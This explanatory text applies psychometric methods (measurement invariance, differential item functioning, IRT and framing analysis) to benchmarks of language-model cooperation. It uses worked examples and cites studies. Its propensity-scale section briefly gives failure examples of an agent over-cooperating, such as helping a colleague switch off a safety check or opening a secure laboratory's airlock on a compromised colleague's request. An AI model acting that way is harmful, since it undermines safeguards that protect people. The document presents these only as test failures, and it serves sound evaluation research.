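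Training is a reason to expect some items to fail invariance in language models. Sühr and colleagues use the example of MMLU, a knowledge test with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A developer who trains a model on legal questions raises its overall score, but it would be absurd to say that its general intelligence has risen. A developer might likewise train a model on thousands of prisoner's dilemmas. The intercept for that game would rise but the intercept for the common-pool game would not, so the prisoner's dilemma would be a bad anchor. Outsiders rarely know enough about the training data to choose anchors on that basis, and choosing whichever items agree assumes part of what the test is supposed to show. Researchers can also use tests of differential item functioning to look for faulty items one at a time.

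### How much a failed test matters

A failed invariance test does not measure how wrong the rankings are. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (Yang and Ma, 2026) reanalysed a survey in which 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions answered twelve questions about four aspects of scientists' trustworthiness. Metric invariance held but scalar invariance did not, and the software could not find a solution for a partial invariance model.

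Yang and Ma then used alignment, a method for finding the scale on which the fewest items differ between groups. It gave usable results for only two of the four aspects. In the new ranking, 62 of the 68 places moved from their original position, by a median of three ranks and at most fifteen, but the two rankings still correlated at 0.97.

Most of this movement in the ranking came from dropping two aspects of the construct, not from the alignment that corrects for non-invariance. When Yang and Ma calculated an unaligned score from the two remaining aspects, 62 places changed rank. Aligning that score moved 36 places, by a median of one rank.

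Researchers also disagree about whether to demand invariance at all. *Non-invariance? An overstated problem with misconceived causes* argues that many failures of invariance come from the arithmetic of scales with fixed ends. When one group's average lies near the top of the scale, its members have little room to differ, and its loadings change even if everyone understands the questions the same way. The paper concludes that such failures have little effect on a scale's relationships with other variables. In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues reject several of these arguments on conceptual and statistical grounds.

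A later exchange narrowed the disagreement. *The mismeasure of culture* criticises the routine use of invariance standards in comparisons between cultures and proposes another way to establish that a measure is valid across groups. *The mismeasure of comparability*, a commentary on it, agrees that invariance alone should not decide whether a comparison is allowed, but questions whether correlations between country scores and outside statistics are an adequate substitute.

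The critics have a good case when a score is used only to predict something else. Someone who only wants to forecast which AI agents will share computing time can check the forecasts. The critics' case is weaker when someone compares two models' scores from different benchmarks and concludes that one model is more cooperative. In the P and Q example, a difference in intercepts was enough to make that conclusion false.

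### Different contexts and different populations

Invariance can refer to two questions. The first is whether a test measures the same thing when the same models take it in different contexts. The second is whether the same items measure the same thing in different populations, such as humans and language models, or models from different developers.

The first question calls for a repeated-measures analysis. Each model contributes scores in both contexts, so the analyst estimates a θ for every model in each context and allows the residuals of matching items to correlate. A model that makes an error about the trust game's payoffs in English may make the same error in Spanish. An analyst who ignored this would treat the repeated error as evidence of a stable trait.

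Invariance alone cannot show that such a trait exists. Loadings and intercepts may be equal in two contexts even if the models that are most cooperative in one are average in the other. Evidence for a general trait must also include a high correlation between the models' θ values in the two contexts. A change in average θ can also be ambiguous. If telling models to maximise their own points lowers all their scores in proportion to the loadings, scalar invariance will hold and the estimated average θ will fall. Whether the instruction made the models less cooperative or just made cooperation harder to observe depends on how the researchers defined the construct.

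Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, treats the effect of rewording a prompt as a matter of reliability and reserves invariance for comparisons between groups. This distinction is mostly one of labels, since two wordings that are supposed to be interchangeable should also give the same averages and rankings. Lin argues that researchers should show at least scalar invariance, or its equivalent for ordered categories, before comparing the average scores of humans and language models. The same standard applies to comparing models with each other if the claim is about the construct and not merely the score.

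A prisoner's dilemma experiment shows why one should not take this for granted. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared several models with published human results over 100 rounds, with either a fixed opponent or changing opponents. People cooperated more with a fixed opponent, while the models cooperated slightly less. If the two conditions had equal loadings, and the game worked in the same way for people and models, the change of condition would have shifted both averages by the same amount, so at least one of these assumptions is false. The researchers ran no significance test, because the data did not meet the requirements of the tests they had considered, and the models' shift was small. Still, the gap between human and model scores depended on which condition the researchers used.

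### Too few models, and too much alike

Nobody appears to have published a full invariance test of language models' cooperation scores across contexts or model families. The closest attempts are on questionnaires. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) stopped before comparing groups because the models' answers did not fit any human personality structure.

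The main obstacle is the small number of models. Six games in two contexts give 12 scores per model. Even a simple configural analysis must estimate 43 quantities: 12 loadings, 12 intercepts, 12 residual variances, six correlations between matching residuals and one between the two sets of θ values. Affonso's benchmark has only 25 models. *Measurement Invariance in Longitudinal Bifactor Models*, which covers tests that people take more than once, cites simulations using the stricter CFI limit of 0.002. In those simulations, 400 respondents were enough to detect only large violations, while 800 were adequate.

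More runs of the same models do not solve this problem. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 300 questionnaire items to 25 models 30 times each. That makes 225,000 answers, but it does not make 750 respondents. A standard formula for the effective number of independent observations is

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where n is the number of observations, m the number in each cluster and r the correlation within clusters. The models' profiles correlated at 0.965 or more from run to run. With n = 750 and m = 30, the formula gives about 26. Contreras accordingly weighted the runs so that each model counted once. Lin calls the mistake of treating such runs as separate respondents pseudoreplication, and warns that the usual statistical corrections are themselves unreliable when there are few clusters.

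Even 25 models may amount to fewer than 25 independent respondents, because models from one developer often share training data and methods, and developers also learn from one another. If the 25 models came from five families of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within families, the same formula would give about eight independent respondents. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard lists some 4,500 models, many derived from a handful of originals. In their view, what population a sample of models should represent is still an open question.

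Contreras tested how much this matters by repeating the analysis with one developer's models left out each time. Most of the factor structure remained, but one of the five factors, verbosity, depended largely on OpenAI's four models. Without them, its similarity to the original factor fell to 0.61, on a scale where 0.95 counts as equivalent.

Similarity between different developers' models is harder to interpret. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) compared five models' responses on four benchmarks and found similarity scores between 62% and 99%. High agreement does not prove dependence, since unrelated people also agree on easy questions. The scores fell when a judging model was given the decisions without the explanations, so part of the similarity may come from how the models write.

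### Cooperation rates of 0% and 100%

A cooperation rate must lie between 0 and 1, but a linear measurement model can predict values outside that range. If the earlier example included a model R with θ = 1.5, R would score 0.8 in context A, ahead of Q's 0.6. In context B the formula gives 1.2, but R can score at most 1.0, which ties it with Q. An analyst would see a smaller loading in B and conclude that metric invariance had failed, when the loading is smaller only because scores are capped at 1.

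CoopEval's one-shot games have the opposite problem of scores near zero. Tewolde and colleagues found that modern models usually defected every time in these games. If every model scores zero on an item, the scores don't vary and the item's loading can't be estimated.

Modelling the probability of cooperation along an S-shaped curve avoids impossible predictions but does not recover the missing information. A model that cooperated in none of 20 trials could have a true cooperation rate anywhere from zero to about 14%. Questionnaire researchers face a milder version of this problem. In *Children Facing the Unknown*, a study of intolerance of uncertainty in children, nobody in the oldest age group received the highest rating on one item, so the researchers had to merge the top two categories for all ages before they could continue. A yes-or-no choice has no categories to merge, so benchmark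 designers would have to change the payoffs until some models cooperate and others do not.

### What researchers can do with few models

The analyst can instead require only approximate invariance. The Bayesian version assumes in advance that differences in loadings and intercepts are probably close to zero. Leitgöb and colleagues illustrate this with a variance of 0.01 (a standard deviation of 0.1), which puts 95% of the expected differences within about 0.2 of zero. The method works best with many groups and many small differences that cancel out. The intercepts for contexts A and B differ by 0.4, which is four standard deviations from the assumed mean of zero. When a difference is this large, the method pulls the unusual value towards the average and distorts the others. Simulations also give no firm guidance on which variance to choose, and with only 25 models, a bad choice is hard to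 correct from the data.

Another option is to create more respondents by giving one model many personas. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies in which GPT-4o mini answered questionnaires as British people of specified age, sex and ethnicity. Each study simulated about 300 people and compared their answers with those of real people. The intended structure appeared in three of the four studies. Configural and metric invariance held between simulated and real people, but scalar invariance held only for the two questionnaires the researchers had developed from simulated data. The spread of simulated scores also differed markedly from that of real people's scores.

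Giving one model many personas increases the sample size but changes the population being sampled. The resulting loadings describe variation among one model's imitations of people rather than variation among models. For example, GPT-4o mini might play a retired nurse as generous in every game and a young trader as selfish in every game. The items would then show high loadings because of stereotypes, even if the model had no consistent tendency when playing without a persona.

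*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) gives a reason to expect this. It tested 37 models as stand-ins for respondents to a Lithuanian workplace survey and found that their answers were too coherent, varied too little and were too similar across models. A statistical formula that used no language model reproduced the distributions, correlations and reliability of the human answers better than any of the 37 models did. Personas are still useful for measuring how far a user can shift a model's behaviour by assigning it a role.

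A more modest approach is to study the available models closely without generalising to all models. Researchers would write many scenarios for each context, have every model play all of them, and compare the models' averages and rankings. With enough scenarios, they could show beyond reasonable doubt that model Q scores higher than model P in context A and lower in context C, even if those were the only two models tested. Extra scenarios also reduce the influence of any one story or payoff table.

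The precision of a correlation between contexts depends on how many independent models are tested. If the scores of 25 independent models correlate at 0.5 between two contexts, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation among models in general runs from about 0.13 to 0.75. A ranking from one context would be almost useless in the other if the true correlation were at the lower end, but a fair guide if it were at the upper end. With 300 independent models, the interval would narrow to between 0.41 and 0.58, but that many independent models probably do not exist.

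## Differential item functioning in cooperation scenarios

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when respondents with equal θ but from different groups have different probabilities of giving a certain response. In a cooperation benchmark, the items are scenarios, the response is the cooperative choice, and the groups could be two developers' families of models.

Psychologists developed the idea of differential item functioning (DIF) for educational tests. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, quote Scheuneman's 1979 definition, under which an item is unbiased if people of equal ability are equally likely to answer it correctly, regardless of their group. Hutchinson and Mitchell knew of no counterpart in machine learning at the time. Researchers have since looked for DIF in language models' answers to mathematics and knowledge questions, but apparently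 not in their choices in social dilemmas.

### DIF and real differences between groups

Two groups can have different cooperation rates in a scenario without any DIF. Suppose 40 models from family A and 40 from family B take a benchmark, and 30 of the A models but only 10 of the B models score high on the other scenarios. In a scenario about sharing a dataset, 80% of high scorers and 40% of low scorers cooperate, whichever family they come from. Then 28 of the A models and 20 of the B models cooperate, a gap of 20 percentage points. Psychometricians call such a gap impact. It reflects a real difference between the families, because models with similar scores on the other scenarios cooperate at the same rate in both.

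The raw gap between two groups can be misleading, as a school mathematics test shows. In the tutorial *Differential Item Functioning*, Briggs analyses the answers of 755 female and 745 male students to 31 questions. On one question, 36.2% of the male students and 30.3% of the female students answered correctly, but the gap almost disappeared when Briggs compared students with similar total scores. On another, the female students led by only 3.1 percentage points, but the difference between students with similar total scores was large enough to count as moderate DIF.

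DIF is uniform when one group is more likely to give the response at every level of θ. It is non-uniform when the size of the gap depends on θ, and the gap may then reverse. In Briggs's illustration of non-uniform DIF, both groups have a 50% chance of success at θ = 0, but one group's curve is steeper. At θ = 1, that group's chance is 82% and the other's is 65%. At θ = −1, the chances are 18% and 35%. In the linear model used for invariance, uniform DIF corresponds to a difference in intercepts and non-uniform DIF to a difference in loadings.

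Training could produce either uniform or non-uniform DIF in a language model. If a developer trains a model family to refuse any request for a password, the training will mainly change how the family's most cooperative models respond to a scenario about sharing access to an account. The less cooperative models would have refused anyway, so the DIF is non-uniform.

### The Mantel–Haenszel procedure

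The Mantel–Haenszel procedure is the most widely used test for DIF that needs no explicit model of the latent trait. The researcher sorts respondents into bands by score, compares the groups within each band, and then combines the comparisons. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (Maeda and Lu, 2025) uses ten bands. The invented example below uses only two, with 80 models matched on their scores in the rest of the test.

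| Score on the other scenarios | Family A cooperates | Family B cooperates | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 6.0 |
| Low | 8 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 3.8 |

The odds of cooperation are the number of models that cooperate divided by the number that do not. Among high scorers, they are 18/2 = 9 for family A and 12/8 = 1.5 for family B, so the odds ratio is 6. To combine the bands, the researcher multiplies A's cooperators by B's defectors in each band, divides by the number of models in the band, and adds up the results. The researcher then does the same with B's cooperators and A's defectors, and divides the first total by the second:

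α = (18 × 8/40 + 8 × 17/40) / (12 × 2/40 + 3 × 12/40) = 280/60 = 4.67

Odds ratios are awkward to compare, because those that favour one group run from 1 to infinity and those that favour the other are squeezed between 0 and 1. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, therefore uses a logarithmic scale called delta:

delta = −2.35 × ln(4.67) = −3.62

A delta of zero means no DIF. The negative sign here means that the scenario favours family A, the reference group, by making A's models look more cooperative than B's. Under the ETS rules that Maeda and Lu describe, DIF is negligible if delta is smaller than 1 in size or not significantly different from zero. It is large if delta is at least 1.5 in size and significantly greater than 1. Anything in between is intermediate.

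The example only just counts as large. The standard error of delta is about 1.36, which gives a 95% confidence interval from −6.3 to −1.0, equivalent to odds ratios from 1.5 to 14.5. Family A cooperates in 65% of cases and family B in 37.5%, so family A cooperates 1.7 times as often, not 4.67 times, because 4.67 is a ratio of odds.

A delta of −3.62 would be very unusual in a professionally written test. Maeda and Lu examined 42,176 questions from American school tests and found a gender delta of 1 or more, in either direction, for only 6%. The people who wrote those questions had followed guidelines for avoiding bias, and designers of cooperation scenarios have had much less practice at avoiding it.

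Eighty models is also a very small sample. Maeda and Lu say each group needs hundreds or even thousands of respondents. With a standard error of 1.36, a delta of −2 would not differ significantly from zero, and the rules would label it negligible. Even large samples do not fully solve this problem. Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that the ETS rule for large DIF often misses items that have it. If a benchmark's designers test 80 models and flag nothing, they have learned little about whether their scenarios are fair. The true uncertainty is also greater than these formulas suggest, because models from one family resemble one another.

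### What to do with a flagged scenario

The designers should find out why the families differ before they remove the scenario. They can read the models' replies to see whether family B misunderstood the payoffs, refused to take part, or understood the situation and chose to defect. If B's models refused because the story mentioned a weapon, the scenario is partly a test of refusal training, and the designers should rewrite it. If B's models are warier of partners who have cheated before, the decision to remove the scenario depends on whether the designers count such wariness as part of cooperativeness.

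The same question arises in school testing, where Maeda and Lu trained language models to predict DIF from the text of a question and then identified which words drove the predictions. Many of those words belonged to minor topics that the test's designers had included on purpose. A question about one of these topics can show DIF because the groups differ in a skill that the test should cover, and deleting the question would narrow the construct.

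DIF in a single scenario often has a modest effect on the overall score. In the example, the two families have equal numbers of high and low scorers, so the whole gap of 27.5 points in the scenario is DIF. In a benchmark of ten equally weighted scenarios, it would move the families' averages apart by 2.75 points. Several such scenarios could seriously bias the comparison if they all favoured the same family, or their effects could largely cancel if they did not. Designers who want to keep the scenario can let its intercept differ between families when they estimate θ, as in a partial invariance model.

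### Logistic regression and item response theory

The Mantel–Haenszel procedure can miss non-uniform DIF. Suppose the low scorers' results in the example were reversed, with 3 of 20 cooperating in family A and 8 of 20 in family B. The scenario would then favour A among high scorers and B among low scorers. The two effects nearly cancel in the combined odds ratio of 1.13. Delta is −0.28, which would count as negligible DIF under the ETS rules.

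Logistic regression can detect both kinds. For each scenario, the researcher fits three models of the log odds of cooperation:

1. b₀ + b₁θ
2. b₀ + b₁θ + b₂ × group
3. b₀ + b₁θ + b₂ × group + b₃ × θ × group

In practice, analysts use an observed score or an estimate in place of θ, and code group as 0 for family A and 1 for family B. If adding b₂ improves the fit by more than chance would explain, the scenario has uniform DIF. If adding b₃ improves it further, the DIF is non-uniform.

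With θ coded as 1 for high scorers and 0 for low scorers, the original example gives b₂ = −1.54 in the second model, which corresponds to the same odds ratio as before. In the third model, b₃ is −0.46 with a standard error of 1.17, so there is no sign of non-uniform DIF. In the reversed example, b₃ is −3.12 with the same standard error, so the researcher would detect the crossing that the combined odds ratio did not show.

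Both procedures usually match respondents on an observed score, which gives every scenario equal weight. Item response theory (IRT) instead estimates θ from a model of how each item works. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items*, write it for two groups as

log odds of the response = aθ + d + γx

Here x is 0 for the reference group and 1 for the other. The discrimination a measures how sharply the item separates respondents with high and low θ, and d measures how easy the item is. The DIF effect is γ, and e^γ is the odds ratio between two respondents with equal θ from different groups. This version covers only uniform DIF, but a researcher can also let a differ between groups.

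To test a scenario, the researcher picks some anchor items and fixes γ at zero for them. The anchors put both groups on one scale, and the researcher estimates each group's distribution of θ on it. The researcher then estimates γ for the scenario and tests whether it differs from zero. The groups can differ in average cooperativeness without distorting the result, provided γ really is zero for the anchors.

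### The anchor problem

DIF tests need anchors for the same reason as partial invariance models. In Chen and colleagues' notation, β is the difference in average θ between the groups. Adding any number c to β and subtracting ac from every item's γ leaves the predicted responses unchanged.

Suppose that two families are equally cooperative, but eight of a benchmark's ten scenarios involve unidentified strangers, whom one developer has trained family B to distrust. Every scenario has a = 1, and the training lowers B's log odds of cooperation by 1 in those eight. Two descriptions fit the data equally well:

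| | Difference in average θ (β) | γ in the eight scenarios | γ in the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| True description | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Alternative | −1 | 0 | +1 |

The alternative explanation is that family B is less cooperative and the two sound scenarios are biased in its favour. Most methods would lead the researcher to this explanation because it requires DIF in only two scenarios instead of eight. Matching models on their scores leads to the same mistake. The eight biased scenarios lower B's scores, so the researcher compares B models with A models that are actually less cooperative. The B models then seem to cooperate too much in the two sound scenarios.

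Chen and colleagues prove that the description with the fewest DIF items is unique if more than half of the items are free of DIF. Under a related condition, their method estimates γ and its confidence interval for every item without any chosen anchors. But we cannot confirm from the responses alone that most items are free of DIF. Strobl, Kopf and colleagues (2021), in *Anchor Point Selection*, point out that this assumption amounts to believing that most items measure only the intended trait. That is plausible for a school test that experts have revised for years, but much less so for a cooperation benchmark whose designers wrote all the scenarios from one template, since any flaw in the template affects most of them.

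Purification is a common remedy for contaminated matching. The researcher tests every item, removes those with apparent DIF from the matching score, and tests again. Briggs describes an IRT version that gives flagged items separate parameters for the two groups, re-estimates θ in each round, and stops when two successive rounds flag the same items.

The procedure is circular because its starting point depends on the items under test. *A New Stopping Criterion for Rasch Trees* notes that a total score is a good basis for matching only if no item has DIF or the effects balance out between the groups. When most scenarios share a bias, as in the example with strangers, purification removes the two sound scenarios first and makes the matching worse. Even in less extreme cases, one faulty item can hide another or make a sound one look faulty. Chen and colleagues add that the final p-values are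 unreliable because the researcher has used the same data to select the anchors and to test the other items.

Purification still helps in many cases. Zwick found that it improves detection when most of the DIF runs in one direction but can worsen detection when the DIF is balanced, and recommends purification when the pattern is unknown. For cooperation scenarios, outside knowledge would be more valuable than purification. If a developer disclosed that it had trained its models to distrust strangers, researchers could choose anchor items that involve only known partners.

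### The same questions in different languages

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) had to solve this anchor problem with real language models in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, a study of translated benchmarks. They gave 102 models a set of 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 models a set of 400 general-knowledge questions in seven languages. All were open models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. The groups in this study are language versions of a test, not different sets of models.

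A classical DIF analysis matches groups on ability (θ), but Dhar and colleagues did not. They explain that such matching is ill-defined here because language itself affects how well the models perform. A model may be better at mathematics in English than in Telugu, so its θ may differ between the two versions.

Dhar and colleagues therefore began by fitting IRT models to each language separately and checking whether the items kept their characteristics across languages. For the mathematics problems, the difficulty rankings in two languages correlated at 0.50 on average. The correlation was 0.35 for the guessing parameter, which is the chance that a very weak model answers correctly, and only 0.10 for discrimination. Noise cannot explain all of this instability, because when they split the models into two halves within one language, the discrimination estimates from the halves correlated at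 about 0.61.

They then ran a DIF test comparing each language with English. They used as anchors the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages, and tested the rest for a shift in difficulty.

| | Mathematics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Tested items with significant DIF, average | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Range across languages | 34% to 63% | 21% to 69% |

Swahili had the highest rate on the knowledge questions and tied with Telugu for the highest on mathematics. Across both benchmarks, the average shift corresponded to a change of about 22 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer, and about 38 points among the flagged items.

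These rates depend on the anchors, which Dhar and colleagues chose for their stable rankings in the same data. A stable ranking does not rule out a shift that all the anchors share. The test also covers only difficulty, because discrimination was too unstable to provide anchors. Non-uniform DIF could therefore also be common.

The study gives mixed support for expecting more DIF in translated cooperation scenarios, where a word such as "favour" or "partner" carries social meaning, than in arithmetic. Difficulty rankings on the knowledge test agreed better across languages in science than in other subjects. But the share of flagged items was highest in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, at 45%, and lowest in the humanities, at 24%. Designers who translate a cooperation benchmark would have to test each scenario instead of guessing which ones are culturally sensitive.

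### When more cooperation is worse

The IRT models above assume that the chance of the scored response always rises with θ when discrimination is positive. This is reasonable if the benchmark scores whether an AI model cooperated, but not if it scores whether the model acted well. A model that always cooperates passes an item about sharing useful data with a colleague, but fails one where a colleague wants help switching off a safety check. A model that never cooperates does the reverse. The two can get the same total score even though they are at opposite ends of the trait.

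Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, propose a response curve for such cases. They distinguish capabilities, where more is always better, from propensities, the tendencies of a system to behave in certain ways, where both too little and too much can cause failure. Their curve builds on older "ideal-point" models from psychometrics. Each item has a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u, and a respondent is likely to succeed if θ lies between them:

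P(success) = A × σ(a′(θ − b_l)) × σ(a′(b_u − θ))

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape. One σ term penalises too little of the propensity and the other too much. If r is half the width of the band, the remaining terms are

a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 and A = 1/σ(a′r)²

The factor A makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the band, however narrow the band is. The adjusted slope a′ makes the curve steeper for narrow bands, which keeps the probability near 0.5 at both limits. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the formula becomes the standard IRT curve for a capability.

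With a = 1 and a band from −2 to +1, the formula gives these chances of success:

| θ | −3 | −2 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(success) | 14% | 55% | 100% | 95% | 55% | 14% | 2% |

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote a rubric for each propensity and had GPT-4.1 read each item and assign the limits of its band, rather than estimating the bands from respondents' answers. They can then find the θ that best explains one model's successes and failures without testing any other model. This avoids the shortage of models that hampers ordinary IRT, but it makes the estimates depend on accurate annotations. In this framework, DIF would mean that an item's true band differs between families, which an annotator cannot detect from the text alone.

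Tests of the approach covered four propensities, not including cooperativeness: preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions on things one does not know about). Twelve models answered about 250 multiple-choice questions per propensity, under instructions that pushed them to one of seven levels from −3 to +3. In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, the estimated θ correlated at 0.9 or more with the instructed level. Introversion was the main exception, with a correlation of only 0.12 for one model. This is good evidence that the method can detect a deliberate change in behaviour, though the effect of instructions to be extremely reckless is easier to detect than a model's ordinary tendencies.

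In a harder test, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues examined whether propensities help predict success on other tasks. They trained classifiers to predict which questions a model would get right, first from annotations of the capabilities each question required and then with the propensity annotations added. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. On six existing benchmarks, adding propensities raised AUROC by 0.0015 when the classifier had been trained on questions from the same benchmarks, which could easily be chance (p = 0.38). On benchmarks that were not in the training data, AUROC rose by 0.019 (p = 0.007), with gains for 10 of the 12 models.

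That gain is real but small. It supports the estimates of θ only indirectly, because the classifiers used annotations of the questions rather than the models' estimated propensities.

### A scale from isolation to over-cooperation

In October 2026, many of the same researchers extended the method to cooperativeness in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li et al., 2026), which provides rubrics and test items for 28 propensities. Their cooperativeness scale runs from −3, for an agent that refuses to work with others even when its survival depends on it, to +3, for one that helps a partner whatever the consequences. At 0, the agent cooperates when joint work raises the expected value of its assigned goal and declines otherwise.

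The rubric's examples show agents failing by cooperating too little or too much. An agent told to lift a beam that needs five other drones fails if it insists on working alone, and an agent guarding a secure biological laboratory fails if it opens the airlock because a compromised colleague asks for cooperation. In an example with a band from −2 to +1, an agent must process its own batch of 50 files. It fails if it processes only 10 to avoid any partnership, or if it takes on 90 to clear a partner's queue and slows its own work.

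This scale measures something different from willingness to make sacrifices. In one example, a salesperson whose goal is to maximise a personal bonus should refuse to share a lead with a colleague. By the same logic, a model told to maximise its own points in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma should defect, and a model that cooperates has too much of the propensity. GPT-4o's cooperation in CoopEval's one-shot games would therefore count as a fault on this scale, even though a scale of sacrifice would rate it as generosity.

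GPT-4o also generated the battery's items, 420 of them for cooperativeness. GPT-5.1 then assigned limits to each item without seeing the intended ones. Both limits matched exactly in 62.1% of the cooperativeness items and were within one level in 97.1%, compared with 30.5% and 83.2% across the whole battery. Romero and colleagues present this only as a check of internal consistency because the items and annotations come from the same rubric and there is no independent ground truth to compare them with.

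None of the generated items has a band that excludes both ends of the scale. Each item tests for either too little cooperation or too much, so within the scale its response curve is close to an ordinary one that only rises or only falls. A model's θ has to be estimated from both kinds of item together. If a model family shares an aversion to one type of story, and most of the items that test for too much cooperation use it, the family's θ estimates will be wrong for the same reason as in the anchor problem. Romero and colleagues have not yet used the battery to estimate θ for any AI system, so nobody knows how often this happens.

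## What happens when the same dilemma is worded differently

A framing is the story and wording around a dilemma with fixed payoffs. A new framing often changes how much language models cooperate, but the models may still be comparable if it affects them all alike. Suppose two invented models play the same dilemma in three wordings:

| | Neutral wording | Story 1 | Story 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model S** | 40% | 60% | 70% |
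| **Model T** | 60% | 80% | 50% |

Story 1 adds 20 percentage points to both cooperation rates, so T stays 20 points ahead. This common shift makes the item easier, meaning that any model is more likely to cooperate. Story 2 adds 30 points to S's rate and takes 10 from T's, so the ranking reverses. This is a model-by-framing interaction, and applying the same correction to both scores cannot remove it.

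To separate the common shift from the interaction, researchers calculate what each score would be if the wording affected all models equally. This expected score is the model's average plus the wording's average minus the overall average. Across just the neutral wording and Story 2, S averages 55%, the neutral wording averages 50% and the overall average is 55%. S should therefore score 55 + 50 − 55 = 50% in the neutral wording. It scores 40%, and the 10-point difference is the interaction. Interaction accounts for 80% of the variation among these four scores, and the common shift accounts for the other 20%. A general difference between the models accounts for none of it, because they have the same average.

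A common shift misleads only someone who compares models tested on different versions, as with models P and Q in contexts A and B earlier. An interaction is a problem even if every model gets the same version, because the choice of version then determines which model scores higher.

### Changes that should matter and changes that should not

A cooperator has a reason to choose differently if the partner is an enemy or if it is the last round, but not if the options are listed in a different order. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. When a finding changes with a meaningful condition of the situation, researchers should limit their claim to the conditions in which it holds. A finding that changes when they turn a paragraph into bullet points depends on how they built the test.

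People can disagree about which changes are meaningful. In *Same Game, Different Story*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) call two framings payoff-equivalent if they offer the same actions and payoffs under different labels. They want a strategically robust model to play the same way in both. By that standard, a model should treat a friend and a business rival alike when the payoffs match, though many people would expect a cooperative person to treat them differently.

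### Business partners and friends

Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, ran an early experiment of this kind. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 four games, each in five social settings, and repeated every combination 300 times. One part of the prompt described the setting, such as a meeting between two chief executives or a chat between friends seeking a compromise, and another gave the game's payoffs, which were the same in every setting.

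Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues later read the cooperation rates for two of these settings off the published charts. In the prisoner's dilemma they were:

| | Business meeting | Friends |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 8.7% | 32.3% |
| LLaMa-2 | 3.3% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4 | 0.0% | 98.7% |

GPT-3.5 was the most cooperative of the three models when the dilemma was set in business and the least cooperative when it was set among friends. These rates were reconstructed from bar charts, not taken from the original records, but someone would have had to misread a bar by almost nine points to create the reversal between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

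By the same split described above, a shift that the models share still accounts for most of the variation in the six rates (73%). The interaction accounts for 16%, and average differences between the models account for 10%. The interaction reverses the ranking because it is larger than those average differences.

GPT-3.5's choices changed least with the wording, but this is not a sign of good judgement, because the model apparently did not follow the payoffs well. In one of the other games, the prisoner's delight, cooperation is the better choice whatever the partner does. GPT-4 always cooperated in this game, while GPT-3.5 cooperated in only 19% of the business versions and 43% of the friendly ones. GPT-3.5's cooperation rates are therefore weak evidence of its preferences.

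Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues measure stability with a score that is 1 if a model makes each choice as often in one framing as in the other, and 0 if its choice always changes with the framing. For the prisoner's dilemma, their formula gives 0.94 for GPT-3.5 and 0.05 for GPT-4. They warn that a model can get a high score by ignoring the game.

### Stories that never state the payoffs

Robinson and Burden (2025), in *Framing the Game*, varied the story much more widely. They had Llama 3.3 write short scenarios based on a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each scenario combined one of ten topics, such as sport or fifth-century politics, with a real or imaginary world and a partner who was an ally, an enemy or a neutral acquaintance. Llama 3.3 wrote 100 scenarios for each of the 60 combinations, or 6,000 in total. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 then made a decision for one of the characters,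 with instructions to disregard future consequences.

| Partner | Llama 3.3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 54% | 65% | 72% |
| Neutral | 49% | 53% | 61% |
| Enemy | 40% | about 47% | 44% |

(The figure for Claude with enemies is an estimate from its other averages.)

All three models cooperated less with enemies, as one might expect of a sensible cooperator. The drop ranged from 14 points for Llama to 28 for GPT-4o.

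Averages hid some much larger effects. GPT-4o cooperated in 59% of both the real and the imaginary vignettes, but among allies in fifth-century politics, its rate fell from 98% in the real world to 37% in an imaginary one. Claude and Llama fell by similar amounts, so the three models mostly shared this shift. Comparing one model's rate in the real world with another's in the imaginary world would therefore be badly misleading, but the models' ranking within either world would hardly change.

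Changing the topic also shifted the models' cooperation rates in largely the same way. In the published rates for three models and ten topics, shifts shared by all the models account for 74% of the variation, average differences between models for 16%, and topic effects that differ by model for 10%. That 10% can still affect how a particular pair of models compares. Llama cooperated slightly more than GPT-4o in vignettes about twenty-first-century world politics (75% against 70%), but only about half as often in vignettes about sport (26% against 50%).

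The models agreed less about individual vignettes. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.514, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two models with the same cooperation rate may therefore cooperate in quite different sets of vignettes.

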